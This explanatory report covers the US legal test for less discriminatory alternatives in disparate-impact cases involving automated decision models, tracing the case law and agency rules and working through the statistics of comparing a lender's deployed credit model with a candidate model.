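# The Less Discriminatory Alternative Test for Automated Decisions: The Legal Duty and the Statistics of a Valid Search

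## The three-step test for disparate impact

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer, lender or landlord can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group protected by anti-discrimination law, such as a group defined by race or sex, regardless of intent. A practice that serves a genuine business need can be lawful despite the disparity, but it may still be unlawful if another practice, called a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), would serve the same need with a smaller disparity. When a statistical model makes the decisions, the proposed alternative is often another model, and whether a better model exists is partly a statistical question.

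Disparate treatment, the more familiar kind of discrimination, is intentional. A lender commits it by telling its staff to refuse applicants of one religion. Refusing everyone who has moved house in the past two years is not disparate treatment unless the lender chose the rule to keep some group out, but the rule may still have a disparate impact if members of one group move more often than others. The defences also differ. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which contains the main federal statute on employment discrimination, an employer cannot use business necessity as a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

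A disparate-impact case moves through three steps, and the burden of proof passes back and forth between the parties. The Supreme Court set them out compactly in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a dispute over promotion exams for firefighters:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity between groups. Lawyers call this the prima facie case, meaning a case strong enough to require an answer.
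2. The defendant shows that the practice is a business necessity. For employers, the practice must be related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity. A defendant that cannot show this loses.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an LDA is available and that the defendant refuses to adopt it.

The three statutes that matter most for access to jobs, housing and credit are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) reads all three as covering practices with a disparate impact. Only Title VII spells out the three steps in its text, and most of the early case law comes from employment.

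### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The disparate impact doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The 1964 text of Title VII had no section on it. Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina where, until 1965, Black employees could work only in the Labor Department, whose best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four all-white departments. When the company dropped this restriction, it required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any department but Labor.

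Neither condition mentioned race, but in North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the same two. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance at the station, and employees who had neither were doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotion. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that the lack of intent did not make the requirements lawful, because Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and it required the employer to show that a requirement is related to the job. Discriminatory effect is now step one of the test and job-relatedness is step two. Duke Power failed step two, so the case never reached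 a third.

The third step appeared four years later, in the Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The Court wrote that if an employer proves its tests are job related, the plaintiff may still show that other tests would serve the employer's interest without a similar racial effect. The Court regarded such a showing as evidence of pretext, meaning that the employer was using its tests as cover for discrimination. The parties in *Albemarle* disputed whether the tests were job related at all, so the Court did not have to apply the third step.

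In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a five-to-four majority made every step harder for plaintiffs. Nonwhite workers at Alaskan salmon canneries had pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery lines, while white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. The majority held that the plaintiffs should instead have compared the people in the better jobs with the qualified people in the relevant labour market, and that they also had to trace the disparity to particular hiring practices. At step two, the employer had only to produce evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court that the justification failed. At step three, the alternative had to be "equally effective", with its cost taken into account. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that a business justification is an affirmative defence,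 an excuse for a harm the plaintiff has already proved, so the employer must prove it.

Congress sided with the dissent on that point. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, it found that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protections, and it wrote the three steps into Title VII. The employer must now prove business necessity, not merely offer evidence of it. Congress kept the rule that a plaintiff must identify a particular practice, with an exception for decision processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis. A model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score could plausibly qualify for that exception. Congress did not define the third step but referred courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

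The 1991 Act also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or setting different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose test produces a disparity therefore has to look for a different test or a different way of using the existing one.

### Automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a person and returns a score, ranking or recommendation that settles or influences a decision about them. Black and colleagues mention tenant screening systems, hiring assessments and credit underwriting models. Many systems learn from past cases. A credit model, for instance, picks up patterns in the records of earlier borrowers who did or did not repay. A person may still make the final decision. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that the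 analysis also works for mixed human and machine decisions, as long as one measures the decisions the process actually produced.

The developer of such a system builds and trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions about people. A large bank may be both, while a small employer is more likely to buy a product from a vendor. Title VII applies to the party that uses the practice, so buying the model does not in itself exempt an employer. However, Cen and colleagues note that a plaintiff who sues the employer may struggle to get information about the model and its training data from a developer that is not a party to the case.

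Plaintiffs usually challenge automated decisions under disparate-impact law because it is hard to attribute intent to a model. Some lawyers, however, would apply disparate-treatment law to a model that takes a protected characteristic as an input, and some have begun to ask whether it also applies to "reasoning" models, whose written reasoning steps can read like a statement of intent.

### Step one in numbers

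A hypothetical lender uses a scoring model to approve or refuse personal loans. It receives 2,000 applications each from groups A and B, and the model approves 1,200 from group A and 900 from group B. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision, so the rates are 60% for group A and 45% for group B. The selection-rate gap is the difference between them, 15 percentage points.

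One can also divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 45/60 = 0.75. This ratio is the basis of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, as the law firm NT Lakis (2026) recounts in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has since concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The agencies wrote the rule for hiring, so applying it to a lender is an analogy. To meet it, the lender would have had to approve 48% of applicants from group B (four-fifths of 60%), which is 960 people rather than the 900 it approved.

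The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. Suppose the lender had received only 40 applications from each group and approved 24 from one and 18 from the other. The rates would again be 60% and 45% and the ratio 0.75, but a handful of different decisions would have closed the gap. Judging how far chance could explain a disparity requires a few statistical ideas.

The 4,000 applicants are a sample from a larger population, which is everyone whose applications the model would decide in the same way, including people who have yet to apply. The gap among the 4,000 is exactly 15 points, but the gap in the population is uncertain because a different 4,000 applicants would have produced a somewhat different figure. Sampling error is the difference between a figure measured on a sample and its true value in the population, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference.

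A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the test presumes true until the data contradict it strongly enough. At step one the null hypothesis is that the model approves both groups at the same rate in the population. If that were so, the best estimate of the common rate would be the overall one, 2,100 approvals out of 4,000, or 52.5%. The standard error of the gap would then be

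√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0158,

or about 1.6 percentage points. The observed gap of 15 points lies about 9.5 standard errors from zero.

That distance determines the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. For the lender it is roughly 2 in 10²¹. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, which for this kind of comparison means a gap of about two standard errors or more. In the version with 40 applicants per group, the same 15-point gap is only 1.3 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 18%, so the data would not rule out chance. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often misread it that way.

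A confidence interval gives the range of population gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The standard error, recalculated without assuming equal rates, is 1.56 points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap gives a 95% confidence interval from 11.9 to 18.1 points. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true gap. An interval is often more useful than a p-value because it shows how large the disparity might be as well as whether there is one.

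The lender's p-value is too small for chance to be a serious explanation, but applicants in group B might have lower incomes or shorter credit histories on average. The lender could raise that at step two, as part of its case that the model measures something the lender needs to know. It could also use the reasoning of *Wards Cove* to argue at step one that only qualified applicants should be compared.

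Courts have long used figures of this kind. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations (standard errors, in the terms used here) as a reason to doubt that chance explained a hiring pattern, and the majority in *Wards Cove* accepted that statistics alone can make out a prima facie case. Courts still disagree over whether a disparity must also be large enough to matter in practice. A lender with a million applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 59.7% would have a gap more than four standard errors from zero, but the ratio of the two rates would be 0.995. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 count of the federal appeals courts in employment cases, in which six endorsed asking about practical size, three opposed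 it and three had no clear precedent. The gap at this report's invented lender would meet either standard, because it is both large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

Step three has almost no such conventions. Auerbach and colleagues leave the first step aside because established statistical methods for it already exist, and devise a test for the third. A plaintiff who presents a candidate model, meaning a possible LDA to the one in use, has no four-fifths rule for how much smaller its gap must be and no customary null hypothesis to reject. The plaintiff is also making two claims, that the candidate has a smaller disparity and that it serves the business need as well as the current model, and sampling error affects the measurement of both. The plaintiff has often tried many models before choosing one to present, which makes a p-value below 5% much weaker evidence than it would be for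 the lender's single gap.

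## What courts and agencies have required of an alternative

At the third step of a Title VII disparate-impact case, an employer is liable if the plaintiff demonstrates an "alternative employment practice" and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. The demonstration must follow the law as it stood on June 4, 1989. The statute does not specify how well the alternative must work, what it may cost or how far it must reduce the disparity. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court described an available practice that "has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs", but it did not explain how much less impact the practice must have or how well it must serve those needs.

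### Effectiveness and cost

The 1989 date matters because the Court's wording had grown stricter. In *Albemarle* (1975), the plaintiff had to show that another test "would also serve" the employer's interest in "efficient and trustworthy workmanship". On a natural reading, an alternative that worked slightly less well could still qualify. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that cost and other burdens help determine whether an alternative would be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice. Fewer than half the justices joined that part of her opinion, but a majority adopted the standard a year later in *Wards Cove*. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, King and Wang (2023) consider the new standard a departure from precedent.

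The date Congress set excludes *Wards Cove* but not *Watson*. Because *Watson* was only a plurality opinion, a court could still conclude that equal effectiveness was never part of the law Congress wrote into Title VII. Appeals courts have tended to keep some version of the requirement anyway. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, required a "substantially equally valid" alternative. A selection test is valid to the extent that it picks out people who will do the job better. "Substantially" seems to allow a small shortfall in validity, but how small is unclear.

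The strictest reading is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which rejected the Uniform Guidelines. The opinion quotes the statute's third step with "an equally effective" inserted in square brackets, because the phrase is not in the text. It takes the phrase from *Wards Cove* and *Watson*, and adds that a plaintiff cannot win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". It argues that a business that turns down a worse or more expensive alternative has an innocent reason, so its refusal is poor evidence of intent to discriminate. That argument works only if disparate-impact law exists to detect hidden intent, and the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, has held that a disparate-impact claim needs no proof of intent. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not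 amend Title VII or bind the courts.

The "debatable" standard would also be very hard to satisfy with data. Any comparison of two models on a finite sample leaves some chance that the alternative is slightly worse. If that chance alone made its effectiveness debatable, hardly any alternative could pass.

Housing law has had a similar dispute. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has issued three rules on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and HUD (2026) recounts their history in a proposal to repeal the current one. Under the 2013 rule, a plaintiff could win at step three by proving that another practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve the defendant's interests. HUD declined requests to add the words "equally effective", partly because they came from *Wards Cove* and partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify. The 2020 rule added those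 words and also required that the alternative impose no materially greater costs or other material burdens on the defendant. A federal court in Massachusetts stayed that rule before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 standard in 2023.

| Source | How well the alternative must serve the need | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Albemarle* (1975) | It would "also serve" the employer's interest | None stated |
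| *Watson* (1988), plurality | "Equally as effective" | Cost counts in judging effectiveness |
| *Wards Cove* (1989) | "Equally effective" | Cost counts in judging effectiveness |
| HUD rule of 2013 | It could serve the defendant's interests | None stated |
| HUD rule of 2020, never in effect | Equally effective | No materially greater cost or burden |
| HUD rule of 2023 | Same as 2013 | None stated |

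Under the 2013 and 2023 wording, added cost does not automatically rule out an alternative, although a defendant can still argue that keeping costs down is one of the interests the alternative must serve. Under the 2020 wording, a material increase in cost would have been enough for the defendant to win.

Employment courts have given cost considerable weight without setting a limit. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), Black and Hispanic applicants for firefighting jobs wanted the county to return to the hiring procedure it had used in the 1970s under a court-approved settlement. The fire chief testified that recruits from those years were just as competent. According to King and Wang, the Ninth Circuit still ruled for the county because there was evidence that its new procedure was more cost-efficient, and the court considered efficiency a legitimate need.

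A 2006 case against Mississippi Power & Light is closer to a dispute over a scoring model. Two employees who had lost their jobs could move into storekeeper positions if they scored at least 180 on an aptitude test. They objected to the cutoff, not the test, and argued for 150, which the company had used from 1989 to 1993. Their proposal was much like lowering a credit model's approval threshold. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the company, which had evidence that the higher cutoff made new storekeepers significantly more likely to become proficient, and specific estimates of the money it saved.

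### The size of the reduction

Under *Ricci*, the alternative's disparate impact need only be "less". The older *Albemarle* wording requires that the alternative lack "a similarly undesirable racial effect". A practice that cut a 15-point gap to 14.9 points would arguably still have a similar effect, so *Albemarle* may require a minimum reduction that *Ricci* does not.

Courts have mostly argued about the size of a disparity at step one, where they call it practical significance. *Disparate Statistics* (Tobia 2017) lists the appeals courts on each side of the split mentioned in the previous section, drawing on an earlier count by Elliott Ko. The First, Third and Tenth Circuits oppose requiring practical significance. The Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh support requiring it, and the Seventh, Eighth and D.C. Circuits have no clear precedent. The difference can decide a case.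 The Fifth Circuit dismissed a gap of 4.5 percentage points as trivial in 1993, but the First Circuit accepted a gap of about one point as a disparate impact in 2014.

Tobia warns that the count may overstate the split, because judges use "practical significance" to mean two things. Some ask how large the disparity is, which he calls a magnitude inquiry. Others ask how far to trust the evidence that a disparity exists, which he calls a confidence inquiry. In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles* (1981), for example, the Ninth Circuit discussed whether a finding of disparity would survive if three more people in the plaintiffs' group had succeeded. A court could have that concern about a small sample and still believe that any real disparity counts, however small.

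Tobia would let courts ask at every step how confident they can be that a difference exists, but at steps one and three he would not let them ask how large it is. He argues that the law aims to remove unnecessary barriers, and that the Supreme Court's formula for the alternative has no qualifier such as "substantially" before "less". On his view, a court that is confident the alternative reduces the disparity at all should not require a larger reduction. A very large organisation might then have to replace its model for a benefit almost nobody would notice, an objection partly answered by the fact that the expense of switching already counts as a cost. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that the reduction should be significant, citing a redistricting case in which the Supreme Court wanted an alternative map to produce "significantly greater racial balance". Relatively few cases reach the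 third step, so the appeals courts have not settled whether their positions on practical significance apply there.

One case, *Zamlen v. City of Cleveland* (1990), shows what kind of reduction in disparity counts. Women who had applied to be firefighters proposed a different way of scoring the entrance exam, which might have moved them up the ranking. But the highest-scoring woman ranked 334th and the city hired about 40 firefighters a year, so the Sixth Circuit doubted that rescoring would get any of them hired. By that reasoning, a candidate model that brings two groups' average credit scores closer together does not count at step three unless it also changes who gets a loan.

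### Two cases against the Boston police

The First Circuit decided two step-three cases involving Boston police officers in 2016, both in opinions by the same judge. The officers lost one, and the court allowed the other to continue.

The First Circuit's *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016) concerned promotion to sergeant. An 80-question written exam made up 80% of each candidate's score, and a rating of education and experience made up the rest. Boston promoted people in strict order of score. In 2005 it promoted 9 of 224 Black and Hispanic candidates (4.0%) and 57 of 401 others (14.2%). In 2008 it promoted 1 of 213 Black and Hispanic candidates (0.5%) and 25 of 291 others (8.6%). The ratios of the two rates are 0.28 for 2005 and 0.05 for 2008, far below four-fifths.

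A disparity that large was enough for step one, but the officers lost at step three. According to King and Wang, the officers proposed adding other components to the exam, such as structured oral interviews, performance reviews and an assessment center, where candidates work through simulated tasks. After an 18-day trial, the district court found that the officers had not proved that any available alternative was at least as valid as the existing exam and would have led to the promotion of a higher percentage of Black and Hispanic officers. The First Circuit affirmed.

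Plaintiffs who try to prove an LDA nearly always fail. King and Wang, lawyers at the employment firm Littler Mendelson, found 40 to 50 cases in which plaintiffs tried, and none succeeded. Often the plaintiffs had evidence for only part of their claim. In *Contreras*, an expert testified that candidates with Spanish surnames tended to do better in interviews than on written tests. The court accepted that interviews would be less discriminatory, but the plaintiffs had not shown that interviews would meet the city's requirement to hire on merit. In *Smith v. City of Des Moines* (1996), an age discrimination case, a fire captain asserted that he could pass the fitness assessment he was proposing, but he had no evidence about how other older firefighters would do.

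King and Wang think the record is unsurprising, since most plaintiffs lack the data, money and expertise to design a selection procedure. Models could change this because, as Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and its biases can be measured under controlled conditions. While an expert in *Contreras* could only predict the effect of interviews, an expert with the lender's data could run a candidate model on the same 4,000 applicants and count the approvals, though getting the data may be the hard part.

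The alternative that survived was in the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016). From 1999 to 2006, the Boston Police Department tested officers' hair for drugs. More than 99% of white people and more than 98% of Black people tested negative. A one-point gap is large relative to failure rates below 2%, and those who failed lost their jobs or had to accept suspension and rehabilitation. The plaintiffs' experts said that the test could not always distinguish drug use from contamination, and that Black people's hair was more likely to absorb contaminants, especially after some cosmetic treatments.

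The plaintiffs proposed keeping the hair test and adding a second stage. Anyone who tested positive would take a series of random urine tests, and the department would act only against those who failed one. The court went through the conditions one at a time:

- **Effectiveness.** Nobody disputed that the negative hair tests were accurate, and the proposal kept them, so the department would still have a relatively unintrusive and easily supervised way to clear nearly everyone. A urine test detects cocaine for only about two days, against up to 90 for hair, but random tests spread over more than 90 days would cover the same period. The department already relied on urine tests to reinstate officers who had failed the hair test and gone through rehabilitation.
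- **Cost.** A jury could find no material difference, partly because the department already paid for urine tests in its rehabilitation programme.
- **Disparity.** If the experts were right about hair, the second stage would clear some Black officers who had not used drugs. Since nobody claimed that urine tests produced more false positives for Black people, the gap would have to shrink.

The court's use of the department's own conduct could matter for automated decisions. A lender that has previously switched to a slightly less accurate model, perhaps because it was easier to maintain, would find it harder to argue that a similar loss of accuracy is unacceptable when it reduces a disparity.

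In an earlier ruling in the same case, from 2014, the court had written that a plaintiff who relies on a large sample to prove the disparity can fairly be required to show "with equal confidence" that the alternative would reduce it. The court later rejected the department's reading that every alternative therefore needs its own large-sample study. If an employer selected applicants by height and the plaintiff proposed tossing a coin, nobody would need new data to see that the gap between men and women would shrink. But a candidate model can seldom be judged without new data. The second stage in *Jones* could only clear people whom the first had flagged, whereas a retrained credit model will usually approve some applicants the old one refused and refuse some it approved, in both groups, so the effect on the gap can only be found by counting.

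*Jones* was a summary judgment ruling, so the court had to assume that a jury would believe the plaintiffs' experts. It held only that a jury could find for the plaintiffs. *Lopez* came after a full trial, and the appeals court deferred to the trial judge's findings of fact. The two outcomes are therefore consistent, and *Jones* is weaker evidence that plaintiffs can win at step three than it first appears.

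### Knowledge and refusal

The plaintiffs in *Jones* also had to show that the department "refuses to adopt" their alternative, a phrase the First Circuit found hard to interpret. The court rejected the reading that an employer refuses an alternative only if it knows the alternative would meet its needs with less disparate impact, because that would turn the third step into a test for intentional discrimination. Several other readings remained. It may be enough that the alternative was available and the employer did not use it, or someone may have to have proposed it. The present tense of "refuses" is also hard to interpret, because most lawsuits concern decisions the employer has already made.

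The court chose between these readings "by default (rather than by decision)", following Seventh Circuit cases because both sides had relied on them. Under *Allen* and a later case, *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), the plaintiff must demonstrate a viable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it. In *Jones* the opportunity came in 2003, when the plaintiffs gave the department a statement by their expert, Dr. Kidwell, describing the two-stage procedure. Only the plaintiffs whom the department selected for dismissal or suspension after receiving the statement could still win on this ground.

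King and Wang object that the Seventh Circuit in effect changed "refuses" to "refused". They think it equally likely that Congress meant to impose a continuing obligation, under which an employer could still be refusing an alternative on the day of judgment. This disagreement matters for automated decisions because the alternative model will often not exist until the plaintiff's expert builds it during the lawsuit. Under *Jones*, that model would not help an applicant whom the lender had turned down the year before. Under the continuing-obligation reading, the lender could become liable by keeping its old model after seeing the new one.

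### What a statistical test needs from the law

Suppose someone offers the lender from the previous section a candidate model. Of the same 4,000 applicants, it approves 1,170 from group A and 930 from group B, while the deployed model approved 1,200 and 900. The selection rates become 58.5% and 46.5%, and the gap falls from 15 percentage points to 12. Both models approve 2,100 loans. Suppose also that 105 of the deployed model's loans and 109 of the candidate's would go unpaid, and that these figures have no sampling error.

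Even with perfect information, the law does not settle whether this candidate is an LDA. With four extra unpaid loans in 2,100, it would probably still serve the lender's need in the *Albemarle* sense, but it would fail a literal requirement of equal effectiveness. It might or might not meet the Seventh Circuit's "substantially equally valid" standard. The smaller gap would be enough for Tobia. A judge who wanted a reduction of practical importance might notice that the ratio of the two rates has risen from 0.75 to 0.795, which is still just below four-fifths.

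A statistician therefore has to settle some legal questions before touching the data. One is what counts as the business need. The lender may care about profit more than about the number of unpaid loans, and the two can rank the models differently. Another is whether to deduct the cost of switching from profit or treat it as a separate condition. A third is whether any loss of performance or reduction in the gap counts, or only one above a certain size. Requiring exactly equal performance is unworkable, because a sample can show at most that any difference between two models is probably smaller than some stated amount. The meaning of "refuses" also affects which data to use. If liability begins when the lender first sees the candidate model, the applicants who matter most are those who apply after that date.

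The burden of proof determines who loses when the data are inconclusive. Title VII defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so the plaintiff must offer evidence of an alternative and also convince the court. If the sample is too small to show whether the alternative model performs as well as the deployed one, the defendant wins. Some scholars would require the defendant to prove that it had looked for alternatives, which would make some of that uncertainty count against the defendant.

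## Whether deployers have a duty to search

Title VII lets a plaintiff win by demonstrating an alternative, but its text does not plainly require an employer to look for one. A deployer could therefore justify the model it has and leave the search to anyone who sues. Black and colleagues argue that a company defending a model with a disparate impact should have to prove that it made a reasonable search for LDAs before deploying it. No court had addressed the question when they published in 2024.

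### The argument from necessity

The proposal places the search at step two, where the defendant already has the burden of proof. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. For nearly any prediction task, many models are about equally accurate but decide differently about individuals, and so produce different disparities. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.
2. A deployer whose model has a disparity is unlikely to have hit on the least discriminatory model of that accuracy, so a less discriminatory one almost certainly exists.
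3. A developer who compares models only on accuracy will probably not come across it. One who also compares them on disparity, and varies a few more of the choices that go into building a model, has a good chance.
4. At step two, the defendant must show that its model is necessary to the business.
5. A model is not necessary if reasonable effort would have turned up another that works equally well and does less harm.
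6. The defendant must therefore show that it made that effort and found nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth point. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a shorter version of the same work, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) write that it "makes little sense" to call a system necessary when a developer could have found a less discriminatory alternative with reasonable effort.

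They also argue that a developer can search more easily than a plaintiff, who may struggle to get the model and its training data. The developer already has both, and trains and compares many versions in the normal course of work. The invented lender's team might have trained 50 versions of its credit model and kept the most accurate. Calculating the selection-rate gap for all 50 would have added little work if the team knew which applicants belonged to which group. Lenders may not know this. Black and colleagues point out that Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally barred lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. Many lenders would have to infer group membership from other data.

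The legal reasoning has two weak points. One is its reliance on the word "necessary". Title VII requires a practice to be "consistent with business necessity", and HUD's housing rule also uses "necessary", but under the official commentary on Regulation B the test was only whether a practice "meets a legitimate business need". A practice can meet a need even if other practices would also meet it, so the argument is weaker for the invented lender than for an employer.

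The other is the move from the fifth point to the sixth. A deployer that never searched might, by luck, be using the best model available. Its model would be necessary in the sense of the fifth point, but the deployer would still lose because it had not searched. The sixth point follows only because the defendant has the burden of proof and would have no other evidence to offer. Requiring a search may be a sensible rule about evidence, but the requirement does not follow from the meaning of "necessary".

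### The burden of proof

One objection is that Congress gave the job of finding alternatives to plaintiffs. If the defendant already had to rule out alternatives at step two, step three would seem to have no purpose. Black and colleagues answer that the court would consider at step two whether the deployer had made a reasonable effort to find alternatives. At step three, the plaintiff could still present one that a reasonable search had missed, such as an entirely new way of making the decision. This answer gives step three a purpose, but it is not evidence that Congress meant step two to include a search.

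Black and colleagues look to case law to support a duty to search. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), the Fourth Circuit held that an employer proving business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three more appeals courts had followed by 1974. These decisions support the duty less than they first appear to, because courts had nowhere else to consider alternatives until *Albemarle* introduced a third step for doing so in 1975. However, *Albemarle* did not overrule them, and the Eighth Circuit has applied the same idea since the 1991 Act.

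One of its cases, *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), concerned a pizza company that barred delivery drivers from having beards. The rule excluded a disproportionate number of Black men, who more often have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The court required the company to prove that it had no effective alternative, and the company lost because it could easily have made a medical exception. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), a suit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the same court rejected an employer's argument that the plaintiff bore the burden on alternatives. But the alternative in *Pizzaco* was obvious, so the court did not have to decide how hard an employer must look for a less obvious one.

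Housing law moved in the other direction. The Second and Third Circuits had required defendants to show that no less discriminatory alternative was available, but HUD's 2013 rule put the burden on plaintiffs. HUD reasoned that neither side would then have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues reply that a duty to search requires only evidence of a reasonable attempt to find an alternative, not proof that none exists.

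The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 come closest to a written duty to search. Under them, an employer that validates a selection procedure should investigate suitable alternatives and make "a reasonable effort" to become aware of them. Some employers have done so. In *Clady*, Los Angeles County had surveyed the exams of more than 100 counties and cities. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), a federal district court found that a fire department had met its obligation to investigate alternatives.

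The Guidelines are still weak support for a duty to search. King and Wang note that two months before the Guidelines appeared, the Supreme Court ruled in *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978) that Title VII does not require an employer to use the hiring method that considers the most minority applicants. They found no decision that reconciles the two. *Furnco* was a disparate-treatment case, so a court could decline to extend it to disparate impact. But the Office of Legal Counsel has since rejected the Guidelines too. A court could still read a duty to search into business necessity, though in most of the country it would be making new law.

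### What the CFPB asked of lenders

Lenders came closest to having a duty to search in practice, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that examines them for compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, expected them to search. According to Black and colleagues, the CFPB reported in its fair lending report for 2023 that it had directed lenders to develop a process for considering a range of less discriminatory models. Lenders also had to document the business needs each model served and the standards they used to judge whether it met them. This documentation is useful because a lender that has written down what counts as adequate performance cannot easily invent a stricter standard when someone proposes an alternative model.

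The CFPB (2025) repeated this expectation in a comment on AI in financial services. It wrote that robust testing should include "searches for and implementation of less discriminatory alternatives", by manual or automated techniques.

In January 2025 the CFPB reported on its examinations of lenders that used AI and machine learning in credit decisions. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025), credit card outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants differed from those for white applicants, and the way lenders had developed or implemented their scoring models may have contributed. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that examiners told lenders to search for models that had less discriminatory impact and met the lender's legitimate business needs. The searches were to be "comprehensive and commensurate with the entity's size and risk profile". Examiners also told some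 lenders to consider models generated by automated testing.

The CFPB thus asked for models that "met" the lender's needs, which is closer to the wording of *Albemarle* than to the "equally effective" of *Wards Cove*. But these were examiners' directions to particular lenders and did not settle what either side must prove in court. Black and colleagues had wanted the agency to write the duty into Regulation B. The CFPB published the findings three days before a change of administration, and federal policy has since turned against disparate-impact liability.

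### How far to look, and what the search leaves behind

A duty to search needs some limit, and nobody has defined one precisely. In a 2019 article that Black and colleagues discuss, Matthew Scherer, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich warned that finding the least discriminatory of all equally accurate models is computationally difficult even with a modestly large dataset. Black and colleagues agree and would require only a reasonable search, judged by the cost of the available methods, the best practices that research supports and the severity of the disparity.

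Under this standard, a deployer could not cite money already spent on its current model as a reason not to replace it. It would have to make any improvement that pays for itself, such as collecting more data about applicants when the gain in accuracy covers the expense. It would also have to record when it stopped searching and why.

Courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care, so some vagueness is tolerable, but the result of a search can depend on where it stops. Black and colleagues report that FairPlay, a company that helps lenders test their models, found no suitable LDA in 100 searches but found some when it ran 300. They take this as a sign that resources are the main constraint. It is also a problem for their standard, because a lender that stopped at 100 could have reported in good faith that no suitable LDA existed. A formal stopping rule could make the choice of when to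 stop less arbitrary, but the legal proposal does not include one.

Deployers may also worry that a search will produce evidence against them, and a cautious lawyer might well advise them not to search. Suppose the invented lender's staff had built the candidate model described earlier, and a manager had rejected it in a memo. A plaintiff who obtained the memo during a lawsuit would no longer need an expert to build an alternative. Black and colleagues accept that a rejected model might be evidence that the defendant knew of an LDA and refused it. The EEOC warned employers in 2023 that they could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm they had considered during development.

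The 2019 article's proposal would have made that advice even sounder. The article argued that it was unfair to hold an employer liable for past decisions because of an alternative model the employer had never heard of. It proposed that a plaintiff should win at step three only if the employer had "actually considered and rejected" the alternative, although a court could still order the employer to change its model for the future. Under that rule, an employer that never searched would face the least risk of liability.

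Black and colleagues would remove the advantage of not searching by making a deployer that had not searched fail at step two. This works only where a court or regulator imposes a duty to search. Elsewhere, a deployer that searches voluntarily and rejects what it finds takes a risk that a competitor that doesn't search avoids. It can avoid most of that risk by adopting a suitable candidate, but then it may face a different kind of lawsuit.

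### The disparate-treatment objection

To find an LDA, a deployer has to measure each model's effects by race or sex and let the results influence its choice. An applicant who is refused by the new model but would have been approved by the old one could complain that the company changed models because of race. The invented lender's candidate model approves 1,170 applicants from group A, while the deployed model approved 1,200, so at least 30 people in that group would lose a loan. If choosing the candidate for its smaller gap is itself disparate treatment, disparate impact law encourages a search whose results the deployer cannot lawfully use.

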